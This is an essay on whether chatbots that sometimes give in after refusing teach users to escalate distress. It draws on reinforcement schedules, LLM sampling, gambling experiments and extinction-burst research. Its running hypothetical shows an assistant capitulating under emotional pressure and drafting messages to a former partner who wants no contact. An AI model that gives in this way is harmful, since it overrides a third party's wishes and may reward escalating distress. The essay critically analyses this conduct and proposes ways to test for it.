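# Do chatbots that sometimes give in teach users to escalate distress?

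## How giving in to distress could reward it

Companies train chatbots to decline some requests, usually because the answer could harm the user or somebody else. But a chatbot sometimes declines a request and then grants it later in the same conversation. If the user has become upset in between, the help arrives just after an expression of distress. Research on learning gives a reason to worry about that timing, because animals and people tend to repeat what has worked. If expressing distress sometimes gets a request granted, users may come to express more of it.

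Suppose a user asks an assistant to write messages to a former partner who has told the user not to make contact again. The assistant declines and suggests talking to a friend. The user asks again, adding that the silence is unbearable, and the assistant declines again. The user then writes in capitals, and in the next message calls the assistant heartless and mentions not having slept for three nights. Some evenings the conversation ends there, but on others the assistant sympathizes and drafts the messages, even though the former partner still doesn't want contact.

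### What counts as a reward

Psychologists say a consequence reinforces a behaviour when it makes that behaviour more likely to recur. In the example, the drafts reinforce pleading if the user pleads more readily the next time an assistant refuses. Nobody can tell from the drafts alone whether they reinforced pleading, because the user might send them, hear nothing back, and be no more inclined to plead than before.

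The reward does not have to be the thing the user asked for. In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), a short guide to training pets, B. F. Skinner counted attention, approval and affection among the important human reinforcements. He wrote that people are always giving these to one another, "whether we mean to be or not". A long and tender refusal might therefore reward pleading too, even if the assistant never wrote a draft. Skinner also stressed that in animal training, a delay of one second destroys much of the effect. People can connect events across far longer gaps, but a chatbot answers within seconds, which is quicker than most friends.

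Negative reinforcement strengthens a behaviour by removing something unpleasant. ("Negative" refers only to the removal.) If the user's panic eases when the drafts appear, the relief can make the user more likely to plead again. A person who gives in can feel relief too. A friend who wrote the messages would be rid of the late-night calls, and so a little more likely to give in next time. A chatbot would not learn from the conversation in this way, because an ordinary conversation does not change the model's stored parameters. Earlier training could still create a similar tendency to give in, since developers tune models towards replies that people prefer, and an upset user may well prefer a yes.

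A schedule is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. Under continuous reinforcement, every plea brings drafts. Under intermittent, or partial, reinforcement, only some pleas do. On a fixed-ratio schedule, the drafts come after a set number of pleas, say every fourth. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number changes unpredictably, so the user might succeed after two pleas one time and nine the next. Interval schedules depend on time. For example, the first plea after an hour would succeed, however many the user had sent before it.

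The example comes closest to a variable-ratio schedule. If every plea had the same chance of success, it would be a random-ratio schedule. For illustration, if that chance were one in five, a user would need five pleas on average. About two in three users would succeed within five pleas, and about one in nine would still not have succeeded after ten. A failure doesn't change the odds of the next plea, so a user who thought the first plea worth sending would have the same reason to send the eleventh.

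Extinction means withholding a reward that used to follow a behaviour, and also the decline in that behaviour that usually results. If the assistant refused every plea from now on, the user's pleading should dwindle. This might take a while, because behaviour rewarded only sometimes often outlasts behaviour rewarded every time (the partial reinforcement extinction effect). The pleading might also briefly get worse first (an extinction burst).

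Shaping changes a behaviour step by step by rewarding only forms closer to some end point. Trainers do it on purpose, but Skinner also described how it can happen unintentionally. A busy mother tends to miss her child's quiet requests and answer the louder ones, so the child gets louder. Once she is used to the new volume, she again answers only the louder calls, and the child gets louder still. A chatbot could shape distress in the same way if it refuses a sad message but gives in to a desperate one. The user may then open the next conversation already sounding desperate.

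The child's voice keeps rising because the mother gets used to the noise. This may not carry over to chatbots, because a model with fixed parameters does not get used to a user from one week to the next. If a certain level of distress got the user drafts in March, about the same level should work in April, so the user would have no reason to escalate further. Continued escalation would need another cause. Perhaps a more desperate message always has a somewhat better chance of working, or perhaps the company keeps making the model stricter in updates, so that last month's pleas stop working.

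### Real distress can be reinforced too

Reinforcement can change how users behave whatever they feel, and without their noticing, so a user who escalates isn't necessarily pretending.

Research on chronic pain offers a close parallel. *Learning and Unlearning of Pain*, a review, describes psychologist Wilbert Fordyce's influential account, in which moaning or limping begins with a real injury. Attention, pity and relief can then strengthen the behaviour, as can a lack of reward for healthy activity, until it continues even without pain signals from the body. The review treats Fordyce's assumptions as confirmed. *Interpretations of partners' responses to pain behaviours* is more cautious. In its account, a partner's solicitous help does not always reinforce the behaviour, an irritated response sometimes may, and a good deal could depend on how each partner interprets the other. The cautious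 version seems the better guide here, because users may take the drafts either as proof that pleading works or as a brush-off.

People can also escalate their distress sincerely, before anyone has given in. Linehan (2015), in *What Is DBT?*, the opening of a treatment manual, describes emotion as a fast way to communicate. When a listener dismisses an important message, the sender repeats it with more emotion. The listener tries harder to shut it down, and both sides escalate until one backs off, often the listener. Linehan developed the treatment, dialectical behaviour therapy, for chronically suicidal people, whom others often accuse of manipulation. She notes that if they improve by learning new skills, this supports their own view that they had lacked the skills to help themselves. Koerner (2012), in *Doing Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, similarly describes clients who escalate to show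 that their reactions are valid.

Both books concern people with severe difficulty regulating emotion, and not every angry chatbot user has that difficulty. But the sequence needs little more than a sender who feels unheard, and a stock refusal can easily make someone feel that way. This also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a user who grows more upset over ten messages may be learning that distress gets results, or may simply be reacting to ten refusals.

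### Why the same request can get two answers

The assistant sometimes gives in partly because of how a large language model, the kind of program behind current assistants, produces text. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. That token is added to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the extended text.

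*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, explains that developers accept the randomness because always choosing the most likely token produces dull, repetitive text. Sampling from the whole vocabulary without adjustment produces incoherent text, because the many unlikely tokens together have a substantial chance of being chosen. Most systems therefore adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) defines a temperature below one as concentrating probability on the most likely tokens, a temperature above one as spreading it out, and a temperature of zero as always selecting the most likely token. A token with probability *p* at temperature one has a probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*) at temperature *T*.

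Suppose a reply to the user's request could begin with only two tokens, one opening a refusal (80%) and the other opening the drafts (20%). At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of the drafts falls to about 6%. At a temperature of 2 it rises to about 33%, and at zero the refusal comes every time. Each token depends on those before it, so a reply that begins with an apology will probably continue as a refusal. As part of a philosophical argument, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) claims that at any temperature above zero, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question, and that sensitivity to context does not explain the difference. Setting the temperature to zero would not quite remove this inconsistency in practice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the randomness that developers add by design from variation that persists at temperature zero, without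 any sampling.

A tenth plea may succeed where the first failed partly because of luck and partly because it gives the chatbot a different input. Barolo explains that the next token depends on everything in the conversation so far. Nine refusals and a description of sleepless nights therefore all affect the chance of a yes, and might raise it from 20% to 40% or lower it to 5%. The user can't see which happened, only that this message worked and the earlier ones did not.

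If a user becomes more upset with each refusal, the message that succeeds will be the most upset one so far. The assistant would then be rewarding the user's greatest distress, even if distress had no effect on its odds of giving in.

### When a changed answer is right

An assistant that never changed its answer would often be wrong, because people leave things out of a first request and may add them in a second. Suppose the user writes that the former partner got in touch this morning to ask when to collect their daughter on Friday, and pastes in the message. A short reply about Friday is now reasonable. The user may be just as upset as before, but the assistant refused because the former partner wanted no contact, and the new message bears on that reason.

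An assistant capitulates when it grants a request it had refused after the user has added pressure, such as capitals, insults, begging or repetition, but no relevant information. A useful test is to imagine the same facts in a calm message. If the assistant would have refused that message, it gave in to the distress rather than responding to the facts.

Some cases are harder to sort because distress can itself be relevant information. If the user says they no longer want to be alive, the assistant should respond differently, by asking about the user's safety and pointing to people who can help. But it should still refuse the original request, because the disclosure has no bearing on whether the former partner should receive the messages.

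The original refusal may also have been a mistake. Suppose the user said at the start that they wanted a letter to keep in a drawer, and the assistant overlooked this. Agreeing after twenty minutes of pleading gives the user the right result, but it is still capitulation, since the user added nothing except pressure, and it could still reward the pleading. The assistant could have avoided that by correcting its mistake at the first calm objection. Skinner gave the mother similar advice when he recommended answering most requests made in an acceptable tone and never rewarding the annoying ones.

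The assistant also cannot check some facts. The user could invent the message about the daughter. If that works, the user may learn to invent facts, which is a problem for refusals but does not teach the user to escalate distress.

### The three links in the claim

The worry that chatbots teach users to escalate distress combines three claims, and each could fail while the others hold.

**Contingency.** Distress has to raise the chance of getting the refused thing. Researchers can test this without human users by sending an assistant scripted messages and comparing how often it gives in to an upset message and to a calm one sent at the same point with the same facts. Comparing the tenth plea with the first would be misleading, because asking ten times gives a user more chances of getting a yes by luck. Because of the coincidence described above, a user could pick up the habit of escalating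 even if distress made no difference, but the habit would probably be weaker, since calm repetition would work equally well.

**Learning** requires that users change their behaviour because of the help they got. Showing this takes evidence about people rather than scripted messages, ideally a comparison between users whose distress brought help and similar users whose distress did not. Without that comparison, the change might come from the breakup, irritation at the refusals, or the traits of people who keep writing to a chatbot late at night. It is also unclear whether users are rewarded often enough to learn. The user in the example may get drafts three times in a year, whereas a laboratory pigeon can receive hundreds of rewards.

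Escalation requires more intense distress, not just more attempts. Someone who gets the drafts on the tenth message could conclude that desperation works, but could equally conclude that persistence works, or that a new conversation or a different chatbot is worth trying. Unpredictable rewards could make users very persistent without making them more upset, and the number of messages would look much the same either way. Distinguishing escalation from persistence requires a measure of how intense each message is, and some reason to think the assistant's answers rewarded that intensity.

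## Persistence after unpredictable rewards: laboratory tasks and slot machines

Psychologists usually test persistence in two phases. During training, one group earns a reward for every correct response and another for only some. The rewards then stop for both groups without warning, and the researchers count how many more responses each group makes. The group that earned rewards only some of the time usually keeps responding longer, which is called the partial reinforcement extinction effect. L. G. Humphreys reported it in 1939 in a study of conditioned eyeblinks, and *Avian Emotions*, a survey of research on fear and frustration in birds, describes it as occurring in many species.

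De Meyer, Beckers and colleagues (2019) ran a simple version with 111 children aged 8 to 12, 49 of whom had ADHD (*Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD*). A touchscreen showed ten coloured balls, which changed places after every press, and each child had to find out which colour was correct. In one group, every correct press brought a thumbs-up and a sweet. In another, about one in five correct presses did. Once a child had earned 20 sweets, the rewards stopped and the child could play for two more minutes.

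In those two minutes, the children who had been getting a sweet every time pressed the formerly correct ball 7.0 times on average, while those who had been getting a sweet one time in five pressed it 19.6 times. ADHD made no reliable difference. The first group kept playing, averaging about 53 presses in all, but mostly tried other balls. Only 13% of their presses went to the old ball, close to the 10% expected from random pressing, compared with 27% in the second group.

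A third group got a sweet for every correct press at first, and the rate was then reduced in steps to one in five. These children learned faster than those who had sparse rewards from the start, and they persisted just as long (19.4 presses). If the same holds for pleading, a company that makes its assistant stricter in stages could leave users as persistent as if the assistant had given in unpredictably from the start.

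### A slot machine that stops paying

James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016), in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, looked for the same effect in gambling. They recruited 122 people from the University of Nottingham to play a simulated slot machine. On each round, a player chose whether to bet 3p or skip. Three reels then spun, and three matching symbols paid between 10p and 30p. Wins came on a random-ratio schedule, on 30% of rounds for some players and 70% for others. The wait between rounds was either 3 or 10 seconds, which made four groups.

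Once a player had won £10, the machine stopped paying for the next 50 rounds, and nobody told the players about the change. James and colleagues measured perseverance by counting how many of those rounds a player still bet on.

All the groups bet less as the losses mounted, but the players used to rare wins kept betting much longer. The regression results imply that players used to winning 70% of the time bet about a quarter as often in this phase as players used to winning 30% when the wait was 10 seconds, and a little under half as often when it was 3 seconds. The wait had no overall effect, but the players who had both rare wins and long waits kept betting longest. More impulsive players also kept betting longer, although this appeared only in the fuller of two statistical models.

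The timing result is less certain than the effect of rare wins. James and colleagues excluded three players who had quit almost at once to protect their £10, all from the group that otherwise persevered longest. If the result holds, forcing a pause between attempts might not make people give up sooner. The researchers raise this concern about compulsory breaks in gambling, and it would also apply to a chatbot that made upset users wait before writing again.

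In both experiments, participants who were rewarded less often also got more practice. When 30% of bets paid out, the average bet gained about 4p, so reaching £10 would take around 260 bets, against fewer than 80 when 70% paid out. The children rewarded less often needed 364 presses to earn their sweets, and the others needed 81. Some of the extra persistence may therefore be habit. The experimental slot machine also paid better than a mechanical three-reel machine, which pays out on about 9% of spins and on which players lose money on average.

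### Why unpredictable rewards might make people persist

The simplest explanation is that people who are used to failing take longer to notice a change. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes partial reward as making extinction harder to tell apart from training. Suppose the user in the earlier example used to get the drafts one time in ten by pleading. If nothing has changed, the chance of 20 refusals in a row is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so such a run is weak evidence that the assistant has stopped giving in. If pleading had always worked, a single refusal would be strong evidence of a change, because it could not have happened under the old rule.

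The chance that nothing has changed also depends on how likely a change seemed beforehand, so it is not the same as the 0.12 figure. If a user initially thought there was a 10% chance that the assistant had stopped giving in for good, 20 refusals should raise that estimate to about 48%. The next plea would still have roughly a 5% chance of working, and sending it takes almost no effort. Someone who keeps pleading after 20 refusals may therefore be making a reasonable bet rather than acting compulsively.

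This explanation fits the direction of the results in both experiments. Under a 30% payout, a player would need nine straight losses before the run had less than a 5% chance of happening by luck, compared with three under a 70% payout. But the explanation can't be complete, because children who had earned a sweet for every correct press could have noticed the change after one failure, yet they went back to the ball seven times on average.

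*Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) summarizes a related account, in which a learner gives up after missing enough expected rewards, rather than after enough failures. Twenty failed pleas amount to two missed sets of drafts if one plea in ten used to work, and to twenty if every plea did. In its simplest form, this account predicts that both users will stop after the same number of missed rewards, but the children did not behave that way. Measured by missed rewards, those used to a sweet one time in five were less persistent. They missed only about four, while those used to constant sweets missed seven before time ran out.

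Abram Amsel's frustration theory gives emotion a larger role. An animal that expects food and finds none becomes frustrated. If it tries again and succeeds, it learns to associate frustration with food, and frustration starts to prompt another try. An animal that has always succeeded never learns this, so when the food stops, frustration only discourages it. The theory also predicts that animals will try harder after a disappointment, for example by running faster down a maze. This explanation comes closest to the worry about chatbots, because being upset would itself become a cue to plead again.

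E. J. Capaldi proposed a similar process that depends on memory. If an attempt succeeds just after a failure, the memory of failing becomes a signal to carry on. The order of successes and failures should then matter as well as their number. For example, two users might each succeed once in ten pleas. One gets the drafts after nine refusals, while the other gets them on the first plea and is then refused nine times. Capaldi's theory predicts that the user who succeeded last will be more persistent, because only that user has learned that a string of refusals can end in drafts. An explanation based on success rate alone would predict no difference between them.

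More recent models describe learning as inference about hidden states. Cochran and Cisler (2019) propose one in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*. In their model, a learner considers several possible states of the world, each with its own prediction about rewards. After each outcome, the learner shifts belief towards the states that predicted it best, and adds a new state if none predicted it well. The learner also tracks how variable the rewards have been. After intermittent rewards, one more failure is not very surprising, so the learner is slow to conclude that the situation is new. The model reproduced the partial reinforcement extinction effect in simulation.

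*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* draws out a further consequence of this approach. Failures should weaken the original expectation if the learner treats the period without rewards as a continuation of training, but if the learner treats it as a separate state, the expectation survives and can return quickly. Partial reward should therefore make behaviour slower to fade but less likely to come back. A user who had always got the drafts might stop pleading soon after the assistant became strict, then start again at full strength after the assistant gave in once.

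Experiments have not settled which explanation is right. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb, in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, concluded that animals have to learn something from the unrewarded trials, which favours theories like Amsel's and Capaldi's. But Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, found no partial reinforcement extinction effect in mice. When two signals brought the same amount of food per second, the mice stopped responding to them at similar rates, even though food followed one signal more reliably. Both teams studied signals that predicted food regardless of what the animal did, so their conflicting results may not apply to pleading, where the user has to act.

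### When richer rewards last longer

Other research suggests that frequent rewards make behaviour more persistent. *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* (Nevin, 2000) compares behaviour to a moving object, with response rate as its velocity and resistance to disruption as its mass. The more reward someone has received in a situation, the more their behaviour there resists disruption. On this view, pleading would be a harder habit to break if an assistant often gave in to it than if the assistant rarely did.

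The basic equation is log(*B*/*B*₀) = −*f*/*r*^*b*, where *B*₀ is the rate of responding before a disruption, *B* is the rate during it, *f* is the strength of the disruption, *r* is the rate of reward in that situation, and *b* is how much the reward rate matters. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and a disruption cuts responding to 10% of its former rate in a situation with few rewards. The same disruption would cut responding to about 32% of its former rate in a situation with four times the reward rate.

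Whether frequent or infrequent rewards lead to longer persistence depends largely on whether each learner has experienced one reward rate or several. Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, carries the abstract of an experiment in which each rat worked for food at a single rate for 20 days before the food stopped. The rates ranged from one pellet every 15 seconds to one every 16 minutes, and rats used to less frequent food persisted longer. *A Comparison of Resistance to Extinction Following Dynamic and Static Schedules* (Craig, 2013) describes this as a general pattern and as evidence against momentum theory. But Behaviorist Book Club reports that when rats learned that one signal meant frequent food and another meant infrequent food, they persisted longer during the signal for frequent food.

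Nevin (2012), in *Resistance to extinction and behavioral momentum*, argues that the theory can accommodate both results because ending a reward that came every time can be disruptive enough to outweigh the extra mass. In all the data he reviewed, animals used to richer rewards had to miss more of them before their responding fell by half. The children who missed seven sweets instead of four fit this pattern.

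Animals and people who experience two reward rates do not always persist more at the richer one, though. Lowe and colleagues compare a rat experiment by Kruse and Overmier with a human one by Svartdal. The rats learned to press one lever after a signal that always led to food, and another lever after a signal that led to food half the time. When the food stopped, they persisted more with the second lever. Svartdal's participants also saw two signals with different chances of reward, but the same strategy was correct for both, and they persisted more after the signal with the better chance. Lowe and colleagues' computer model reproduced both results. In the model, rats that no longer expect food turn to the lever they used when food was uncertain, which looks like persistence on that lever. This can't happen when there is only one rewarded strategy to learn, as in Svartdal's experiment.

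There is little direct evidence from people. Costa, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, had students press a button for snacks or money and then made the button much harder to push. Their pressing declined less when rewards had been more frequent, but the size of the rewards made no difference. Rewards were available throughout, so the study tested tolerance for effort rather than persistence without reward.

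Evidence closer to distress comes from children who hit themselves or other people. Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory*, report on six children whose therapists at first rewarded this behaviour with a favourite item or a break from a task. The therapists rewarded it often in one room and less often in another, and marked the rooms with different colours. They then taught the children to ask for the reward instead, and finally stopped rewarding either behaviour. Relative to its original level, the destructive behaviour came back less strongly in the room with less frequent rewards for all six children, but in raw numbers this was true of only three. One boy hit out more often in that room (11 times a minute, against 9.8 in the other), and counted as a success only because he had started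 from a higher level there.

Momentum theory also predicts that rewarding other behaviour in the same setting will make the unwanted behaviour more persistent. If so, an assistant that was helpful with everything else could make pleading more persistent without ever giving in to it. Mitteer and colleagues found little support for this prediction, as rewarding the children's polite requests less often reduced relapse in only one of the three. They regard the theory as an imperfect guide, and Kranak, Falligant and colleagues (2025), in *On the Prospective Application of Behavioral Momentum Theory and Resurgence as Choice*, also note that it has recently come under scrutiny.

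The single-rate experiments seem the better guide for a user who knows only one chatbot, and they suggest that occasional success will produce the longer-lasting habit. A user who moves between a lenient chatbot and a strict one is more like the rats with two signals. If both companies then stopped their chatbots from giving in, this user might plead longer with the one that used to be lenient.

### The trouble with near misses

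Comparing chatbots with slot machines requires care about which gambling findings to use. One popular idea, which Skinner suggested in 1953, is that near misses, such as two cherries and a lemon, keep people playing. A sympathetic refusal in which the chatbot almost agrees seems similar to a near miss.

Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, found surprisingly weak evidence that near misses prolong gambling. In a much-cited experiment by Kassinove and Schare, players who had seen near misses on 30% of spins made about 10 further bets after the wins stopped, compared with 6 or 7 for players who had seen them on 15% or 45%. But the number of bets varied greatly within each group. Ghezzi and colleagues ran three experiments to try to replicate this result and an older one. Only one experiment showed an effect of near misses, and the most effective frequency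 in it was 66%. Neither of Reid's two attempts to replicate the older result reached statistical significance.

Another well-known study, by Côté and colleagues, did find that near misses prolonged play. However, near misses during training predicted wins, which they don't on real slot machines. A near miss came before every win, so a player who saw one had a 75% chance of winning on the next spin.

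Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests, replacing the wins after training with either near misses or less similar losses. Pigeons made fewer responses with near misses in one version of the experiment and more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant. Among 178 students who went on playing after the wins had stopped, the type of loss made no significant difference either. Near misses may still have an effect that this kind of test doesn't detect. In a further experiment, even a light that had reliably signalled food failed to make pigeons persist once the food stopped.

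A partial refusal may also differ from a near miss on a slot machine, such as two cherries and a lemon. The reels give no information about the next spin, but a chatbot that offers an outline of the messages may be closer to writing them. Pisklak and colleagues make a similar contrast with basketball, where a shot that nearly goes in helps the player improve. By sending the same follow-up after different kinds of refusal, researchers could measure whether softer refusals make the chatbot more likely to comply later.

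### More pleas, or more desperate ones

The partial reinforcement extinction effect concerns what happens after rewards stop, comparing rewards that had come sometimes with rewards that had come every time. It does not show that giving in sometimes is worse than giving in every time while the rewards continue, and it involves no comparison with never giving in. A user whose pleading had never worked would have no history of success to sustain it. While the assistant still gives in now and then, extinction has not begun, and the user keeps pleading because it still works.

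How long people persist also depends on their alternatives. Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, note that field studies often find partial rewards less effective than constant ones. Tree planters, for instance, planted less when only some of their work earned a bonus. In Hochman and Erev's experiments, people chose repeatedly between two options. Compared with constant rewards, partial rewards made people choose the rewarded option much less while the rewards lasted and slightly more after they ended. Overall, partial rewards were more effective only when the alternative was unattractive. This suggests that occasional success would make a user most persistent late at night, when no friend is awake to talk to.

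None of these experiments with sweets, money or points gave people a way to show more desperation. Each press on a coloured ball counted the same however hard the child pressed. Every bet on the slot machine was 3p, and James and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to study bet size to learn whether losing players raise their stakes. The results therefore support the prediction that someone who sometimes gets the drafts will keep asking through more refusals, but not that their pleas will become more distressed.

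## Outbursts when a reward stops, and whether they can be taught

When a behaviour stops being rewarded, it can briefly become more frequent or forceful, which is called an extinction burst. A burst might make a user's pleas more desperate, though persistence by itself would not. An assistant that held out against the first pleas and gave in during a burst would be rewarding the user at their most upset. How serious this is depends on how often bursts happen and whether rewarding one makes the next more likely.

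### How common bursts are

In *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment*, Lerman and Iwata (1995) examined 113 sets of data from applied research in which therapists had stopped rewarding a problem behaviour. The behaviour became more frequent at first in 24% of them, although clinicians had long assumed that such bursts were common. The rate was 36% where therapists only withheld the reward and 12% where they combined this with another procedure. The gap may partly reflect differences between the cases, because the treatments were not assigned at random. In *Descriptive characteristics of extinction bursts*, Muething, Cariveau and colleagues (2024) reviewed the records of 108 clinical cases and also found a rate of 24%.

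These figures depend on what counts as a burst. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* points out that Lerman and Iwata counted one only if the behaviour rose above its highest level from when it was still rewarded. One very bad day before treatment could therefore hide a real increase afterwards.

Whether researchers find a burst also depends heavily on the length of time they examine. In *An Analysis of the Extinction-Induced Response Burst*, Katz (2018) gave six pigeons blocks of five sessions in which they could earn food, followed by blocks of eight in which they mostly could not, and repeated this at least five times. Katz found no bursts over whole sessions. Bursts sometimes appeared in the first minute without food, usually in the first session of a block, but the same pigeon might burst on one occasion and not on the next. The results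 also depended on whether the comparison was with the average session with food, the last one or the highest one. Nist and Shahan likewise found far more bursts in rats when they looked at the first minute rather than whole sessions.

A burst of pleading might last for only three messages, so a company would probably miss it if it compared users' average distress in the weeks before and after making its assistant stricter. If the company looked only at the first few messages after the change, it could see a burst where there was none, because distress varies from minute to minute and will sometimes be unusually high by chance.

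### Bursts after occasional rewards

The evidence for bursts is particularly weak for behaviour that has been rewarded only sometimes. *Early extinction effects following intermittent reinforcement* (Lattal, Kuroda and Cook, 2020) reports three experiments. In the first, pigeons pecked for food on a variable-ratio schedule that alternated with one based on time. In the other two, rats pressed levers for food that became available at unpredictable intervals, averaging 30 seconds. The researchers then stopped the food or, in the third experiment, broke the connection between pressing and food. Increases in responding were rare and followed no clear pattern. In comparisons of single minutes with equivalent minutes from training, the pigeons exceeded their earlier rate in 44 of 360 cases, and the rats did so in two of 20 cases in each experiment.

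The reward history that makes behaviour last may be unlikely to produce a burst when the reward stops. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, associate bursts with the sudden loss of a reward that had come every time, and long persistence with rewards that had come only sometimes. In their view, both responses are useful in nature. An animal whose reliable food source fails should try hard for a moment and leave if the food is really gone, while an animal used to scarcity does better to keep looking. The popular argument about chatbots attributes both effects to unpredictable rewards, which supposedly create a habit that is hard to break and that flares up when somebody tries to break it.

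A user who is used to getting the drafts one time in ten would be slow to notice that the assistant had permanently stopped giving in, so an outburst would have no obvious moment to begin. If this reasoning is right, the most likely trigger for an outburst is an update that suddenly makes a permissive assistant strict.

Some experiments support this contrast. In a set of experiments from 1963, whose abstract appears on Behaviorist Book Club, rats earned water with every response. When the water stopped, they tended to respond faster and make each response last longer, and this tendency was stronger the longer they had spent on the schedule. But Alessandri and Lattal (2025), in *Response-force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion*, cite an experiment in which bursts were no more likely after food for every response than after food for every fifth response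 on average. One in five is still fairly frequent, so the result doesn't show what happens at one in ten or one in fifty.

How badly someone wants the reward at that moment seems to matter too. *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated* (Lambert, Hayward and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier randomized trial with 69 adults with disabilities. Nearly all of them rolled a die to earn a snack or half a minute of a sound they liked, and some had to work much harder for each reward than others. Just before the rewards stopped, 36 people could have almost as many as they would have taken for free, while the other 33 got only one. After the rewards stopped, 19 of the 33 had a burst, compared with 7 of the 36. The people who got only one reward also persisted more, especially if each reward had previously taken a lot of work.

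Lambert and colleagues then tested whether the amount of work a person would do for a single reward before giving up predicted their persistence. The two measures were correlated across 90 people, but too weakly to guide treatment for any one person. A sudden increase in pleas may therefore reflect how much the user wants the drafts that night more than anything the assistant did in previous weeks, and a company would have trouble predicting which users would react this way.

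### Frustration or spare time

The traditional explanation of a burst comes from Amsel's theory that frustration makes an animal try harder. The psychologist Timothy Shahan has proposed an explanation that does not need emotion. A rat does not press a lever while it is eating, so when the food stops, it has more time to press.

Suppose a rat takes one second to press the lever and five seconds to eat the pellet, so it can press ten times a minute. If the food stops and the rat keeps pressing at the same pace, it can press 60 times a minute because it no longer spends time eating. The count rises sixfold, although the rat is not pressing any faster or harder.

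Shahan treats this as a competition between activities. In a simple version of the theory, the rate of responding is

*B* = *kV* / (*V* + *E* + 1/*A*),

where *k* is the highest possible rate, *V* is the current value of responding, and *E* is the value of collecting and eating the food. *A* is how strongly the food arouses the animal, and 1/*A* represents the pull of everything else it could be doing. While the food keeps coming, Shahan assumes that eating is worth as much as responding, so *E* equals *V*. When the food stops, *E* drops to zero at once because there is nothing to eat. *V* depends on past experience, so it falls more slowly. For a short time the rat still expects pressing to pay and has little else to do.

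The theory calculates *V* as a weighted average of past rewards:

*V* = Σ(*R*ₜ/*t*) / Σ(1/*t*),

where *R*ₜ is the number of rewards in the minute that lies *t* minutes back. The latest minute has the most weight, the one before it half as much, and the one before that a third as much. If a rat has earned ten pellets a minute for five minutes, *V* is 10. After one minute without food it is about 5.9, after two minutes 4.2, and after five minutes 2.2.

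For illustration, suppose that *k* is 100 presses a minute and that *A* is one twentieth of *V*. The rat presses about 45 times a minute while it gets food and 83 times a minute just as the food stops. The rate then falls to 64 after one minute, 47 after two and 20 after five. A rat that had earned one pellet a minute would go from about 4.5 presses a minute to 4.8, and then quickly slow down. Nobody would notice a burst that small, so the theory can explain why bursts are hard to find after sparse rewards.

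Shahan and colleagues have since tested the prediction about rich rewards. According to Behaviorist Book Club, rats used to six-pellet rewards showed a larger and longer burst than rats used to one-pellet rewards, and a model of this kind fitted the results well. Behaviorist Book Club also reports that an alternative reward made the burst smaller in a companion experiment.

Toler (2025), in *Extinction Bursts Reexamined*, tested the role of eating time more directly. Rats and pigeons earned food with every response until the food stopped partway through a session. Every animal seemed to burst when Toler counted all responses, but no bursts remained after leaving out those that overlapped with time the animals would otherwise have spent eating. This fits another of Nist and Shahan's findings, that bursts look more common when researchers include eating time in the earlier response rate.

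In Toler's second experiment, pigeons showed bursts of responding most often when food suddenly stopped, and less often when it kept arriving for free or for a different response. That result fits either explanation, because a pigeon that is still being fed also has less reason to be frustrated. The first experiment fits the frustration explanation less well, because there was no extra responding left for frustration to explain.

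Shahan also objects that psychologists have used frustration to explain opposite results. Skinner, for example, thought it helped explain the decline in pecking, because a frustrated pigeon coos and flaps its wings instead.

A user who gets drafts also spends time editing them, sending them and waiting for a reply, while a user who is refused can go straight back to typing. The number of pleas per evening could therefore jump after a refusal even if the user was no more upset than usual. A fairer measure would be the number of pleas per hour the user was free to plead. If the messages also become angrier, frustration or something like it is the more plausible cause, because spare time wouldn't explain the anger.

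### Whether people push harder

A few experiments have measured the force of each response, which is closer to the intensity of a plea. Alessandri and Lattal discuss three older ones in which force rose after rewards stopped. In one, by Holton, children aged 3 to 8 pushed a lever, and their first four pushes without a reward were harder on average than their last four with one. Trotter found similar brief increases in rats.

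The equipment may partly explain both results. During training, it stopped recording the force of a push once the push was hard enough to earn the reward. During extinction, it had no such cutoff, so a push of the same strength could produce a higher reading. In the third experiment, Notterman's, force also rose sharply, but only back towards its level before training.

Chat records could mislead researchers in the same way as Holton's lever. If an assistant gives in after one angry line, the user has no reason to write the next five. If it holds firm, all six lines appear in the record, so the user seems to have become angrier.

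Alessandri and Lattal's own experiment avoided this problem by recording force continuously. Fifteen students at the University of Lille pressed a sensor with the left thumb. Each student first pressed as hard as possible for 20 seconds, and the researchers set that student's standard at 80% of the force they were exerting at the end. The students then earned a point, worth one cent, for each second their force reached the required range. For five students this range was 50% to 65% of the standard, and for another five it was 100% to 125%. The last five began with the higher range and moved down in steps to the lower one. After 12 to 20 minutes of training, the points stopped for five minutes.

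Whether the students had an outburst depends on which part of training is used for comparison. Their peaks of force were generally higher in the first minute without points than in the last minute of training. But only five of the 15 students ever exceeded their highest peak from all of training, excluding the first two minutes, when they were still getting used to the task. One of those five did so only near the end. Average force in the first minute without points was somewhat higher than before, although some students pressed more softly.

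The peaks also had other causes. The points stopped just after a break, and three of the ten students whose range never changed had already been pressing hard after breaks while they could still earn points. Force also became more variable in general, so some unusually hard presses were to be expected. Alessandri and Lattal concluded that there was no systematic sign of a burst.

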